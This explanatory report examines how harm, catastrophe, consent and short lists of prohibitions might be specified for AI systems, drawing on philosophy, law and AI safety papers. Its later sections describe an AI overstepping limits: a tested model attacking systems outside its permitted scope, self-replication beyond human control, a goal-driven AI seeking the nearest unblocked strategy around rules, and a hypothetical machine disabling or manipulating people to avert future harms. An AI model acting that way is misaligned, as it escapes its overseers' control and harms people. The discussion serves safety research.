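Richens and colleagues get similar results by comparing an action with a default action. The default for a passerby is to leave a sick stranger untreated, so a passerby who does this causes zero harm. If medical guidelines require a doctor to give drug A and the doctor does nothing, the expected harm is 0.3, because 30 in 100 patients die who would have lived with drug A. Doing nothing has the same effect on the patient in both cases, but the doctor's default reflects a duty to treat, so information about welfare can't determine it.

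Neither group gives a general method for choosing the default, and the baselines of impact measures have the same problem. Beckers and colleagues point out a danger in taking the default from accepted practice. Suppose a doctor prescribes a recommended medicine and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action, and the harm is zero by definition. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that someone who asks whether the medicine harmed the patient wants to compare taking it with taking no medicine.

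#### The alternatives

Suppose a doctor could have given either of the two drugs. Twenty in 100 patients die after taking A, and B would have saved all of them. If the default utility is that of surviving, the definition of Beckers and colleagues implies that A harmed those 20, and so harms as many people as B. Richens and colleagues make this objection to a later, quantitative version of the definition. People don't normally call a medicine harmful because another one would have worked better for some patients. Beckers and colleagues allow the default to vary with the situation, so they could set it to each patient's outcome without treatment. That would restore the difference between A and B, but only by using the same comparison with no treatment that Richens and colleagues use.

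Whether a machine has harmed someone can also depend on which alternatives are listed. In another case from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car detects a stationary car that it will hit in eight seconds. The manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to take control, so the self-driving car steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. He would have been hurt much worse if the car had done nothing. Bob says that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him.

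If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him whichever side is right. Beckers and colleagues therefore add the notion of *strict harm*, which also requires that the alternative would have been no worse for him than what happened. The car did not strictly harm Bob if it could only steer into the fence or do nothing, but it did if it could also have alerted him and he is right about his driving. Their definition makes clear that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car had, though it doesn't resolve the dispute.

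#### The paths

Even a complete measure of welfare might not be enough to define harm. Richens and colleagues compare two cases with the same causal structure and the same ranking of outcomes. In one, a thief takes $1 from a man to preempt another thief, who would have taken $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive because his captor is about to torture him to death. Both victims end up better off than they would have been, but most people would say the thief harmed his victim, while many would say the shooter didn't.

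Richens and colleagues get those verdicts by excluding the effect on the other thief in the first case but including the effect on the torturer in the second. They justify this on the grounds that the shooter fired to prevent the torture. That explains the difference well, but the thief was also responding to a rival, so a machine would need some account of which reasons count.

### Objections from philosophy

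Bradley argued in 2012 that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. Beckers and colleagues report that he considered preemption and the difference between harming and failing to benefit especially serious problems. They answer the first problem with a precise definition of causation and the second with the default utility.

The default utility is a weaker answer, because it replaces one disputed judgment with another. Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage, since people who disagree about harm can at least find out whether they disagree about the default, the options or the facts. That would help a court or a regulator more than a machine that has to act before anyone has settled the disagreement.

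In non-comparative accounts, harm doesn't depend on how well off the person would otherwise have been. In the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's version, quoted by Richens and colleagues, someone harms a person by causing pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. This could appeal to engineers, because a program may be able to detect an injury without estimating anyone's utility.

Beckers and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which Veronica saves Betty from drowning but accidentally breaks her arm while pulling her out of the water. Shiffrin holds that the rescue harmed Betty. On a comparative account, it benefited her overall, provided that the alternative was to let her drown. Beckers and colleagues say that whether the rescue harmed Betty depends on whether Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking her arm, and on whether the default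 outcome is that Betty is unhurt or that she drowns. They find the second default quite defensible, because getting out alive was presumably all that mattered to Betty.

Richens and colleagues make two replies to non-comparative accounts. First, to say that an act *caused* a broken arm, we still have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Second, people can be harmed without ending up in a bad state. Someone who wins the lottery and loses half the money to a thief is still rich, but the thief has surely harmed them.

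The list of bad states, though fairly short, is also a judgment about welfare. A rule based on it would stop a robot from pulling Betty out of the river if the robot expected to break her arm, and would let the robot take half of a lottery winner's money. Designers could add an exception for rescues and a ban on theft, but each addition requires another decision about what matters to people.

### Inferring harm from behavior

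*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how far overseers can tell from a system's behaviour whether it expects its decisions to do harm. The paper assumes that the agent chooses actions using an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where people observe it. Harm is defined by the counterfactual comparison with a default, and utility is either 0 or 1.

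They prove that the agent's behavior limits how much harm the agent could expect to cause, but doesn't determine the exact amount. For example, a system that prescribes a drug with the survival rates of A and B could expect a harm anywhere from 0 to 0.2 and still behave the same way.

Observers can infer even less about fairness from behavior. Bellot and colleagues define a fairness gap as the difference between how well a person does and how well the agent believes they would have done as a member of another group. If 70% of one group do well, the gap could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. The range includes zero at every success rate, so observers can never conclude from behavior alone that the agent means to be unfair.

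Observers may also be unable to predict what the agent will do in new conditions. In one example, a medical system has learned the effects of two treatments, and doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the earlier data equally well. In one model, the first treatment works for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%, so nobody can tell from the earlier data which treatment the system will choose.

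These results assume that observers can record how well off each person is. If the agent pursues a goal of its own that is only correlated with this record, observers can infer less. If they don't know how the goal relates to the record, they can infer nothing from the agent's behavior about which actions it would prefer in new conditions. So even an outside check needs an agreed measure of utility.

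### Defining a catastrophe

Some researchers care less about whether a system does any harm than about whether it destroys most of what people value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that theorists often compare an AI's performance with the best or worst possible result. But a system can fall short of the best result and still do a lot of good, and a malicious system would aim for the worst. Most researchers worry instead about a system that causes a disaster while pursuing another goal.

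Marklund and colleagues therefore use two other reference values. The baseline value, *V∅*, is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, *V⊥*, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, this is a random sequence of states that is independent of the designer's reward function and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For any *η* between 0 and 1, performance *V* is *η*-catastrophic if

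*V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅*.

If a robot knocks over a vase, the outcome is slightly below the baseline, which is bad but far from catastrophic. At *η* = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better for people than an arbitrary world.

They calculate both values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares, with one randomly placed square that people want to reach and another they want to avoid. Before the agent arrives, people have brought the world close to the good square, and they keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from what people have already achieved and 3.7 from the further progress they expect to make. The orthogonal value is 0, because a state chosen without regard to either square is as likely to be near one as the other. Performance of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

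Marklund and colleagues give a richer example using Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A designer wants a particular city, and a player has spent a long time building it. If the game world has a billion cells with 440 possible contents each, a very short program can fill them at random, but the result will almost certainly contain no city and none of the buildings the designer most detests, such as ones shaped like giant spiders. The researchers argue informally that any program that short produces a world without a city, because describing even one good building takes more code.

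This definition has the advantage that nobody has to list the possible catastrophes in advance. Because the baseline includes the oxygen in the air, the definition can cover it, although the robot in Alice's room could not have learned to value it. But the designer's reward function still determines both reference values. If we reverse every score in the grid and leave people's behavior unchanged, the baseline falls to −7.8, below the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues accept that their definition is meaningful only when the baseline exceeds the orthogonal value.

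The reward function also represents only the designer's preferences. If the designer doesn't care about the neighbors, an agent can ruin their lives without causing a catastrophe in this sense. And because performance is an average over possible outcomes, the definition can miss a small chance of disaster. Suppose an agent in the grid has a 99% chance of raising the value from 7.8 to 8 and a 1% chance of reducing it to 0. Its average is 7.92, above the baseline, so its performance isn't catastrophic to any degree.

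### Counting deaths and injuries

Designers could avoid estimating anyone's welfare by counting deaths or injuries. A hospital system can check whether a patient is alive without knowing what that patient enjoys or hopes for. But 20 in 100 patients die with either drug, so total deaths don't distinguish A from B. The system still needs a default and a causal model to recognize that B does more harm.

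A count of deaths also depends on a judgment about welfare, because it treats all survivors as equally well off. Suppose drug A leaves every survivor in lasting pain, while B has no such effect. Let *q* be the utility of a life with that pain, where a life without it has utility 1. Without treatment, 50 of the 100 patients would have survived free of that pain, so A's expected harm is *0.5 · (1 − q)*, and B's is still 0.2.

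| Utility of life with the pain | Expected harm of A | Expected harm of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a count of deaths assumes this) | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

Someone who counts only deaths has set *q* to 1, perhaps without noticing. Designers can count injuries too, but then they have to decide which conditions qualify and how many injuries are as bad as one death. Engineers make the same kind of decisions when they limit how hard a robot may press against a person.

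Defining harm by a count of deaths is a value judgment, and often a sensible one. Nearly everyone agrees it is bad to kill patients who want to live, and a hospital can audit a count of deaths much more easily than an estimate of happiness. A rule against raising the death rate would prevent many of the worst mistakes a medical system could make. But it would permit a drug that left everyone in pain, and it would forbid the system from helping a dying patient stop an unwanted treatment that would keep her alive for another month.

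## Can two physically identical acts differ in whether they wrong someone?

A ventilator does the same thing to a dying patient's lungs whether she asked for it or refused it. Her doctors are caring for her if she asked for it, but violating her right to decide what happens to her body if she refused. Neither a count of deaths nor a measurement of the air pressure in her lungs distinguishes the two cases.

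Consent makes a similar difference to many ordinary acts.

| What someone does | With consent | Without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts out a patient's appendix | Surgery | Battery |
| Punches a man in the face | Boxing | Assault |
| Wheels Alice's bicycle out of her shed | Accepting a gift | Theft |
| Sits down in her living room | Being a guest | Trespassing |

Heidi Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compares consent to magic because people can remove someone else's obligation just by deciding to. She thinks this ability is part of being an autonomous person. If Alice couldn't release her neighbor from his duty to stay out of her house, she would have less control over her own life.

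These pairs support an argument against purely physical rules:

1. Two acts can consist of the same movements and have the same immediate effects.
2. One of them can wrong a person while the other doesn't, because she consented to only one.
3. A rule that considers only movements and immediate effects must treat both acts alike.
4. Such a rule therefore misjudges at least one of them.

Let *d(a)* describe the movements and immediate effects of an act *a*, and let the rule be any function *f* of that description. If *d(a) = d(b)*, then *f(d(a)) = f(d(b))*, so the rule treats both acts the same. A sharper camera or a cleverer program won't distinguish them, because they match in every detail that the description covers.

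The argument shows that the rule makes mistakes, but not how many. If a share *q* of the acts that fit a description are wrong, a rule that must allow or forbid them all misjudges a share at least as large as the smaller of *q* and *1 − q*. Suppose 100 people wheel bicycles out of sheds on Alice's street and two of them are thieves. A rule that allows them all makes two mistakes, and a rule that stops them all makes 98. Two mistakes in 100 may be acceptable for bicycles, but they are hard to accept for surgical operations.

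### Wronging and harming

The difference may not show up in how people fare afterward. Suppose a stranger enters Alice's house while she is away, sits in her armchair for ten minutes, and leaves everything as it was. She would probably be frightened if she found out, but she never does, so her life goes no worse than if he had stayed outside. Under a definition of harm that compares these two outcomes, he has not harmed her (unless her utility function includes intrusions she never learns about). He has still wronged her, because she had a right to keep him out.

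A boxer whose opponent breaks his nose is in the opposite position, because he has been harmed but not wronged, provided that both agreed to fight and kept to the rules. The philosopher Joel Feinberg relied on an old legal maxim that no wrong is done to someone who consents. *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011) states his version as the claim that a person cannot be "wrongfully harmed" by conduct to which he has fully consented. The conduct can still harm him, as the punch harmed the boxer.

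A rule against harm would therefore stop the boxing match and let the stranger into Alice's house, while a rule against acting without consent would do the reverse. Designers who care about both harm and consent need both rules and must decide which takes priority when they conflict.

Some philosophers think that Feinberg's principle is too strong, because people may have duties to one another that consent doesn't remove. *Consent to Harm* (2009) asks whether violating someone's dignity breaches such a duty. Richard Wright (2006), in *A Question on Consent*, explains that tort law deals with wrongs to individuals and criminal law with wrongs to the public, and that an individual can't consent on the public's behalf.

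Hurd allows that consent sometimes gives only a "stained permission", meaning that the act is still wrong in some sense even though it violates nobody's rights. Suppose Alice owns her grandmother's letters and, in a bad mood, tells her brother he can burn them. If he does, he violates none of Alice's rights, but he may still have acted badly. So even a complete record of who has consented to what would not be enough to determine which acts are right.

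### How much the argument rules out

The acts in each pair are identical only when considered apart from what came before them. Alice told her neighbor he could have the bicycle before the gift, but said nothing to anyone before the theft. A description of the whole week, including her words, her written messages and the state of her brain, would therefore differ between the two cases. The argument refutes rules based only on an act and its immediate effects, but not every rule based on a description of events, because a wider description might include the facts on which consent depends.

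Designers would still have to work out which of those wider facts matter. In *On Brute Facts* (1958), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gives the example of ordering potatoes from a grocer, who delivers them and sends her a bill. In a society that has buying and selling, her owing him money consists in nothing beyond these facts. But if she and the grocer are making an amateur film, the same events may create no debt, even if she later eats the potatoes.

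Anscombe calls the simpler facts "brute" relative to the fact they support. The fact that the grocer carted potatoes to her house and left them there is brute relative to his having supplied her with potatoes, which is brute relative to her owing him money. She argues that nobody can list in advance every circumstance that would break one of these links, because one can always imagine a further circumstance that changes the conclusion again. Signing a form usually amounts to consenting to an operation, but not if the patient signs it in a training exercise. Perhaps it does after all if she and the surgeon have agreed to use the exercise form for the real operation.

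This makes it impossible to write a complete rule for recognizing consent, but a rule that treats a signature as consent may still be right nearly all the time. Anscombe also says that we ordinarily don't need to search for special circumstances, because there usually aren't any, and those that exist usually come to light readily.

John Searle developed a more systematic account of such facts. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he gives their usual form as "X counts as Y in context C". Certain noises count as an English sentence, saying certain sentences counts as making a promise, making certain promises counts as entering a contract, and entering certain contracts counts as getting married. A banknote works as money only because people collectively accept it, whereas a knife cuts because of its physical structure. Most money exists physically only as magnetic traces on a bank's disks.

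Searle's account helps show where a program could check permission most reliably. If a bank balance is little more than a record, a program can get nearly all the relevant facts by reading that record. Alice's ownership of her bicycle is partly like this, since it depends on a society's rules about property. Her right not to have someone cut her open seems to depend much less on such rules. Similarly, in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, Tom Dougherty (2019) thinks that the ethics of property are at least partly conventional, but that the moral facts about sexual consent hardly vary between societies. When permission concerns someone's body, a record is better understood as evidence that the person gave it.

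### Is consent a state of mind or a communication?

Suppose Alice has silently decided that her neighbor may borrow her mug. If he takes it before she tells him, philosophers disagree about whether he wrongs her. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is only an attitude. On this view, as *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) explains, telling the neighbor merely informs him of a permission he already has. He would still be to blame if he thought she didn't want him to borrow the mug, but he wouldn't have violated her rights.

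Dougherty argues that consent always requires public behavior, and requires communication when the stakes are high. The two sides have tried to settle the matter with examples. In one, Jane wants Jim to come to her pool party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken tells Jim that he isn't welcome, and Jim comes anyway. Alexander and colleagues consider Jim a guest who wrongly believes he is trespassing. Dougherty replies that Jane's request to Ken was itself public behavior, so Jim can be a guest on his view too. He doubts that more cases like this will change anyone's mind.

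Dougherty distinguishes, however, between whether an act is permissible and how bad it is, and he accepts that acting against someone's will is much worse than merely acting without their communicated consent. Suppose a nurse draws blood from two patients without asking. One was willing but hadn't said so, and the other was unwilling. On Dougherty's view, the nurse acted impermissibly both times but did something far worse to the unwilling patient. An observer who knows only what the patients communicated can't tell which act was worse.

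The best argument for the importance of communication is in Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*. Arnold, a patient, wants an operation he doesn't strictly need. Beth, a surgeon, is willing to perform it but determined not to violate his rights. If his consent depends on a private attitude, nothing he says or signs can assure her that he has consented, because he could say or sign the same things without that attitude. She may refuse to take the risk, and then he can't get the operation. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent must ordinarily be enough to give it, even if the person didn't inwardly mean it.

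Suppose Beth operates on 100 patients who have all clearly agreed, but one of them was secretly unwilling. If consent is an attitude, she has wronged that patient, although she isn't to blame. If Bolinger is right and nothing suggested to Beth that the patient didn't mean it, she has wronged none of them.

Bolinger holds that behavior can signal consent only if nearly everyone in the community knows that it does and people can generally avoid it without giving up much. Someone who tells a flatmate "feel free to borrow my car for the weekend" can't complain afterward that the flatmate took it without permission. Context can also cancel a signal, as when people are told that a tornado siren is only a test. When a mistake would be serious and would mostly harm the other person, one has to look for stronger evidence. Someone who seems to be flirting, for example, has given only a weak signal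 of willingness, and it would be easy to ask.

How strong the evidence of consent must be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If acting without consent is *c* times as bad as failing to act when the person did consent, acting has the better expected outcome only when the probability of consent is above *c/(c + 1)*. For borrowing a pen, *c* might be 1, which gives a threshold of 50%. For an operation, *c* might be 100, which gives about 99%. Choosing *c* is a value judgment.

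This dispute affects how consent could be built into a specification. If consent is an attitude, a system has to estimate what people privately decide, using their words only as evidence. If communication is enough, the system has to know a community's conventions and observe whether people follow them, which is considerably easier. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* argues that what gives permission is not always an attitude, always behavior, or always a mixture of the two. If so, a system might have to track different things in different situations.

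### When agreement doesn't count

Even on the communicative view, a system must still consider the person's mind, because agreement gives permission only if the person is competent, suitably informed and free from duress. Hurd proposes that agreement fails to give permission under the same conditions that excuse wrongdoing. Youth, insanity and involuntary intoxication can remove the capacity to make a meaningful choice, and duress can remove the opportunity.

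Hurd holds that only "non-natural" duress invalidates consent. A woman with appendicitis who must choose between an operation and death gives valid consent to the operation, but a woman who agrees to an operation because a man threatens to kill her does not. The two women may be equally frightened and have equally bad alternatives, but their cases differ in where the danger comes from and whether anybody had a right to create it.

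The law doesn't apply a single standard either. McJunkin (2026) points out that American causation law treats choices made under force, coercion, fraud or mental impairment as insufficiently autonomous, and that the law of sexual consent differs.

A designer who wants a rule for operations could forbid them all, require a signed form, or have the system work out what the patient really wants. These rules fail in different cases:

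| Situation | Forbid every operation | Require a signed form | Follow a model of what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man threatens her son unless she signs | Leaves her alone | Operates | May operate, since she would rather have surgery than see her son hurt |
| A doctor lies to her about a harmless mole | Leaves her alone | Operates | Operates, unless the model corrects her false belief |
| She is unconscious after an accident | Lets her die | Lets her die | Operates if it predicts she would agree |
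| She signed yesterday and says no today | Leaves her alone | Operates, unless someone cancels the form | May operate if it predicts she will be glad later |

### Forbidding both acts

A total ban on an act requires no information about anyone's mind. It works well when almost nobody has a reason to want the act, so a household robot could be built without any ability to punch people. But it is a bad rule for surgery, gifts and visits, which are valuable partly because people can agree to them.

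English criminal law takes this approach to some injuries but makes exceptions. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 6 of 1980)*, the Court of Appeal held that most fights are unlawful regardless of consent, because people shouldn't hurt each other "for no good reason". It exempted properly conducted sports and reasonable surgery. Anyone applying these exceptions has to decide what counts as a good reason or as reasonable, so the exceptions make the ban depend on values.

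Charles Foster, in *Tongue Splitting, Nipple Excision, And Ear Removal*, describes a later case that tested those limits. A tattooist removed an ear and a nipple and split a tongue, each time with the customer's consent. The Court of Appeal refused to treat these as tattoos or piercings. In a passage Foster quotes, it calls them "medical procedures performed for no medical reason" and suggests that only a qualified person can perform elective surgery reasonably. The tattooist later pleaded guilty and received a 40-month sentence, according to Kingsley Napley's *Tongue splitting, ear removal and branding* (2019). An identical cut by a qualified surgeon might have been lawful. The customer would have consented in both cases, so the difference lay in who made the cut and why.

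A ban also fails when doing nothing would wrong someone. Once the patient on the ventilator withdraws her consent, someone has to touch her to remove the tube. A rule against touching patients would keep her on the machine against her will. Similarly, a robot that has borrowed Alice's bicycle can't avoid the question of consent by doing nothing after she asks for it back.

### Relying on a record

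A signed form gives a program a record of consent that it can check. This corrects many of the mistakes of a purely physical rule and lets other people examine the decision later. But the identical-acts argument still applies, because two operations can involve the same cuts and the same signed form even though one patient signed freely and the other under threat. Adding a witness helps with threats made in the room, but not with threats made the night before.

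The tattooist's customer had signed a form before losing an ear, as the legal database Casemine notes, but the form didn't make the operation lawful. Bolinger gives a simpler case in which, because of a mix-up, a nurse hands a doctor a form that appears to have the patient's signature, though the patient never signed. Bolinger says the doctor would be blameless if she operated but would still wrong the patient and owe compensation. On this account, permission comes from something the patient does, and the form is only evidence of it.

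Designers can improve records by making them expire, requiring a waiting period, or giving the patient an easy way to cancel. Each addition reduces mistakes, but Anscombe's point about special circumstances suggests that no list of additions will remove them all. Requiring a record would also forbid many ordinary acts, such as entering a friend's house when she has waved you in from the kitchen window but recorded nothing.

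Designers can handle a spoken "stop" better by letting any refusal override the record. A program would need to recognize refusals, but not judge whether the patient meant them. This rule would sometimes interrupt an operation because of a confused remark under sedation, but that may be better than ignoring a real refusal.

### Modeling what the person wants

When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, a model that predicts what she would say is probably the best guide available.

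When a patient consents because of threats or lies, her present wishes are a poor guide to whether her consent is valid. The woman whose son is in danger sincerely wants the operation to go ahead. To see that her agreement is void, the system must recognize that nobody had the right to put her in that position, which is a fact about other people's duties, not her preferences. The woman who was lied to about her harmless mole also wants her operation. Designers could ask what she would want if she knew the truth, but she may have many false beliefs, including one about where her surgeon went to school, and somebody has to decide which of them are serious enough to void her consent.

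Wanting something also differs from permitting it. Bolinger notes that a host can invite a man he dislikes while hoping the man won't come. The man still has permission to come. Conversely, Alice may want someone to take her old bicycle without having decided to let anyone take it. Even philosophers who regard consent as an attitude generally don't identify it with a desire. A perfect ranking of Alice's preferences could therefore leave out whether she has given permission.

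A system could instead try to predict Alice's decisions, and hand her bicycle to her neighbor whenever it was sure she would say yes, but she still wouldn't have agreed. *Consent interaction and the value of shared understanding* objects to treating consent only as a way of controlling what others may do, because how people obtain that control also affects their relationships. If the neighbor asks her himself, Alice can refuse, lend him the bicycle for a week, or tell him that the brakes don't work.

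## Can a short list of prohibitions stand in for a model of human values?

A system that has to recognize every wrong would need to know a lot about people's rights, reasons and circumstances. Some researchers think a machine can be safe without recognizing most wrongs. They would give it only the few prohibitions that matter most, such as a ban on starting a pandemic, and leave other moral questions to people. These prohibitions still reflect human values, because somebody has decided that pandemics are bad, but they include far less than a model of everything people value.

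### Safety without the rest of ethics

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, calls this idea the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). *Safety First*, an online post that collects his statements about it, gives a fairly exact version. It assumes people have a formal model that predicts what will happen if an AI carries out a plan. Dalrymple thinks they can find a set of features of the predicted events, each scored at 0 or below, such that humanity very probably avoids extinction and comparable disasters if every score stays near 0. He also thinks people can keep all these scores near 0 with technology within their reach.

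It is easy to find a feature that would protect humanity if it stayed at 0, or one that people can keep at 0, but harder to find one that meets both conditions. A feature that loses a point for every human death would protect humanity, but nobody can keep it at 0. A feature that loses a point for every nuclear explosion is much easier to keep at 0, but it doesn't cover engineered germs.

Dalrymple also describes the property he is looking for, *Q*, by a chain of implications:

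*all principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone*.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better. A world that followed all those principles would satisfy *Q*, and satisfying *Q* would rule out killing everyone. But *Q* would leave out most of ethics, including who should inherit Alice's house.

He compares this to protecting your hearing. You can be confident that music won't damage your ears if it stays below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music. A meter can check whether the music stays below that limit, though somebody had to decide that hearing was worth protecting. The limit works only as a rule for protecting hearing, since it permits a quiet threat and forbids a loud fire alarm.

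The hypothesis is also meant for a limited period. According to an explanation quoted in *Safety First*, Dalrymple is optimistic about finding rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone has a better solution. During those weeks, the AI might do a few bounded jobs, such as supplying clean water. Relying on the rules for decades could be risky.

### Boundaries between people

Dalrymple hopes to build *Q* from the boundaries that separate people from their surroundings, drawing on work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. He thinks boundaries may be a natural abstraction, a category that very different minds would find useful regardless of their values.

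The formal tool is the Markov blanket, a concept from probability theory. A set of variables *B* is a Markov blanket around an inside *I* if anyone who knows *B* learns nothing more about *I* from the outside, *E*:

*P(I | B, E) = P(I | B)*.

For Alice, the inside might be her organs and thoughts, the boundary her skin and senses, and the outside everything else. Designers would forbid the AI from crossing such boundaries at several levels of its model of the world.

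Dalrymple contrasts cancer with violence and pandemics. An attacker or a virus crosses a person's boundary from outside, so an AI that protects boundaries could prevent those deaths. Cancer develops inside the boundary, and the AI would have to cross it to intervene. He accepts that such an AI probably couldn't be used to stop people dying of cancer, because *Q* only has to make survival likely. The contrast is less clean in practice, because a carcinogen leaked by a factory also crosses people's boundaries, and so does a vaccine that protects them against a pandemic.

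The equation can't identify a violation by itself. Suppose one person stabs Alice and another shouts her name. The knife reaches her organs through her skin, and the sound reaches her brain through her ears. If designers describe her boundary in enough detail and use short enough time steps, the equation can hold in both cases. They could add that a violation must damage the boundary. That would distinguish the knife from the shout, but it might miss a poisoned drink that Alice swallowed herself. It would also count a surgeon's incision as a violation unless the designers brought in consent.

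Persuasion is harder to classify. A machine that talks Alice into giving away her savings influences her thoughts through speech, and so does one that tells her that her train is late. If every influence on her thoughts counts as crossing her boundary, the machine can't speak to her at all, but if none does, it may manipulate her freely.

Someone also has to decide whose boundaries count. In 2022 Dalrymple described a "night watchman" AI whose score would depend on the worst-treated citizen, with violations of a citizen's boundaries lowering the score. He said the citizens might include AIs as well as people. Cows, companies and countries also have insides and outsides, and you can draw a Markov blanket around a thermos flask. Boundaries may also conflict. Police who break down a door to stop a beating cross a household's boundary to protect a person's, and probability theory can't determine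 which matters more.

### Harm that breaks no rule

Even with well-defined boundaries, a machine could do great damage without crossing one. It might run the whole economy until nobody remembered how to grow food, then stop, or it might buy up all the drinking water. The night watchman's score would cover the water example because it falls when citizens lack basic natural resources, but only because Dalrymple thought of resources beforehand.

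*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* calls a related worry the "nearest unblocked strategy". An AI with long-term goals may look for the most effective plan that its other commitments still permit. If a new rule prohibits that plan, the next-best one may be nearly as harmful. The danger is greatest for a system that searches widely for ways to reach its goal. A system with no long-term goal has no reason to look for gaps in the rules, though it may still accidentally do harm that they don't prohibit.

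### Prohibited behaviors

Designers can instead forbid particular actions by a machine. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, discusses nine such prohibitions. It separates bans on unacceptable *uses* of AI, which constrain people, from bans on unacceptable *behaviors*, which the system must avoid even when someone asks for them. For example, an assistant must not spy on a neighbor through a webcam, even to fulfill a legitimate request.

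They write that a red line ideally has three properties. People can clearly define and measure the behavior it prohibits. Violations are obviously unacceptable because they do severe harm and conflict with social norms. The red line applies in all places, times and contexts.

The table puts their nine examples in rough order, from those that need the least human content to those that need the most.

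| Prohibition | What a checker has to know | A harmful act it permits | A harmless act it may forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | What counts as a copy, and who started it | Misusing the original | Making a backup before a disk fails |
| Breaking into computers | Who has authorized access | Misusing access it already has | Unlocking a system to stop a gas leak |
| Impersonating a human | Whether people know they are talking to a machine | Lying about everything else | Playing a human character in a game |
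| Physical attacks on people | What counts as a body, an injury and an attack | Persuading someone else to attack | Shoving Alice out of a truck's way |
| Unauthorized surveillance | Who agreed, and what monitoring is proper | Watching someone who agreed without reading the terms | Noticing a stranger's collapse on a camera |
| Disclosing private information | What is private, who agreed, what the law requires | Spreading an embarrassing public record | Telling a medic about an unconscious man's allergy |
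| Advice on weapons of mass destruction | The user's intentions and knowledge | Helping with an ordinary bomb | Teaching a student about germs |
| Defamation | What is true, what damages a reputation, local law | Ruining someone with a true secret | Writing satire |
| Discrimination | Which groups and differences matter in this context | Treating everyone equally badly | Offering a medical test only to women |

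Russell and his co-authors say that the last three rows (weapons advice, defamation and discrimination) fall short of their criteria. Whether weapons advice helps someone depends on what that person intends and already knows. Defamation law has gray areas and varies between countries. The groups that discrimination law protects also vary between countries.

Self-replication, at the top of the table, presents a different difficulty. A program might detect it fairly reliably, but a copy does no harm merely by existing. Copying is dangerous because it may put a system beyond human control. The item easiest to define is therefore not the one most people would find most obviously wrong.

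The list is consistent with Russell's general argument that avoiding harm requires information about what people value. He and his co-authors say red lines aren't meant to cover all undesirable behavior. The criterion of obvious unacceptability also depends on human values, though people apply it before the machine runs. But the list narrows what his argument can establish, because a system could avoid copying itself without any information about Alice's preferences. It would still need that information to avoid most other ways of making her life worse.

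A clear definition doesn't guarantee compliance either. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked systems outside its permitted scope even after the instructions listed which ones were allowed. Russell and his co-authors consider the difficulty of compliance useful, because a red line that requires more than a simple output filter pushes developers toward better safety engineering. They don't necessarily advocate making any of the nine red lines law.

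### When a sensible rule gives a dangerous answer

A short list can also go wrong if the machine follows it faithfully. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that a powerful machine could reach disastrous conclusions from the idea that causing harm is much worse than failing to help. Many theories in deontology, the family of ethical theories based on duties and prohibitions, include this idea, and it is why they look suited to safety.

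Suppose a typical life contains 10 units of pleasure and 4 of pain. If harm counts twice as much as benefit, creating that life scores 10 − 8 = 2. If harm counts three times as much, the score is 10 − 12 = −2, so having a child is wrong, and a machine might conclude that humanity should die out.

A machine could hold this view and simply refuse to help with fertility treatment. D'Alessandro worries about a machine that expects to be used to create enormous numbers of people. If its duty is to minimize its future wrongs, it might disable about 10¹⁰ people now to avoid helping to create 10²³ later. If it may not use force, it might still persuade people to stop having children. He doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between very skillful persuasion and manipulation.

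This objection is stronger against a general duty to avoid harm than against the red lines, because a machine that must not attack people has no reason to prevent births. But the wording of the red lines matters, because a rule to "minimize attacks" could justify an attack today to prevent two tomorrow, whereas "do not attack anyone" restricts the machine's own next action.

D'Alessandro then considers adding absolute safety rules to a moral theory, so that the machine does what the theory recommends unless a rule forbids it. Almost every action has some tiny chance of killing someone, so a rule against any such chance would stop the machine from acting at all. A rule that permits actions that are at least 99.9% safe would let it act, but would give it no basis for choosing between two forbidden options. If its only options were to cause a thousand deaths or to cause human extinction, both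 would violate the rule equally. Small risks also add up, so a machine that takes 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one.

Dalrymple's features avoid part of this problem because they score a whole course of events instead of one action at a time. But people would still have to decide how much total risk to accept. D'Alessandro concludes that safety should take priority over morality when catastrophic harm is at stake, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction. He doesn't share the hope that a simple moral rule will give safety that priority.

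### Leaving the details to courts

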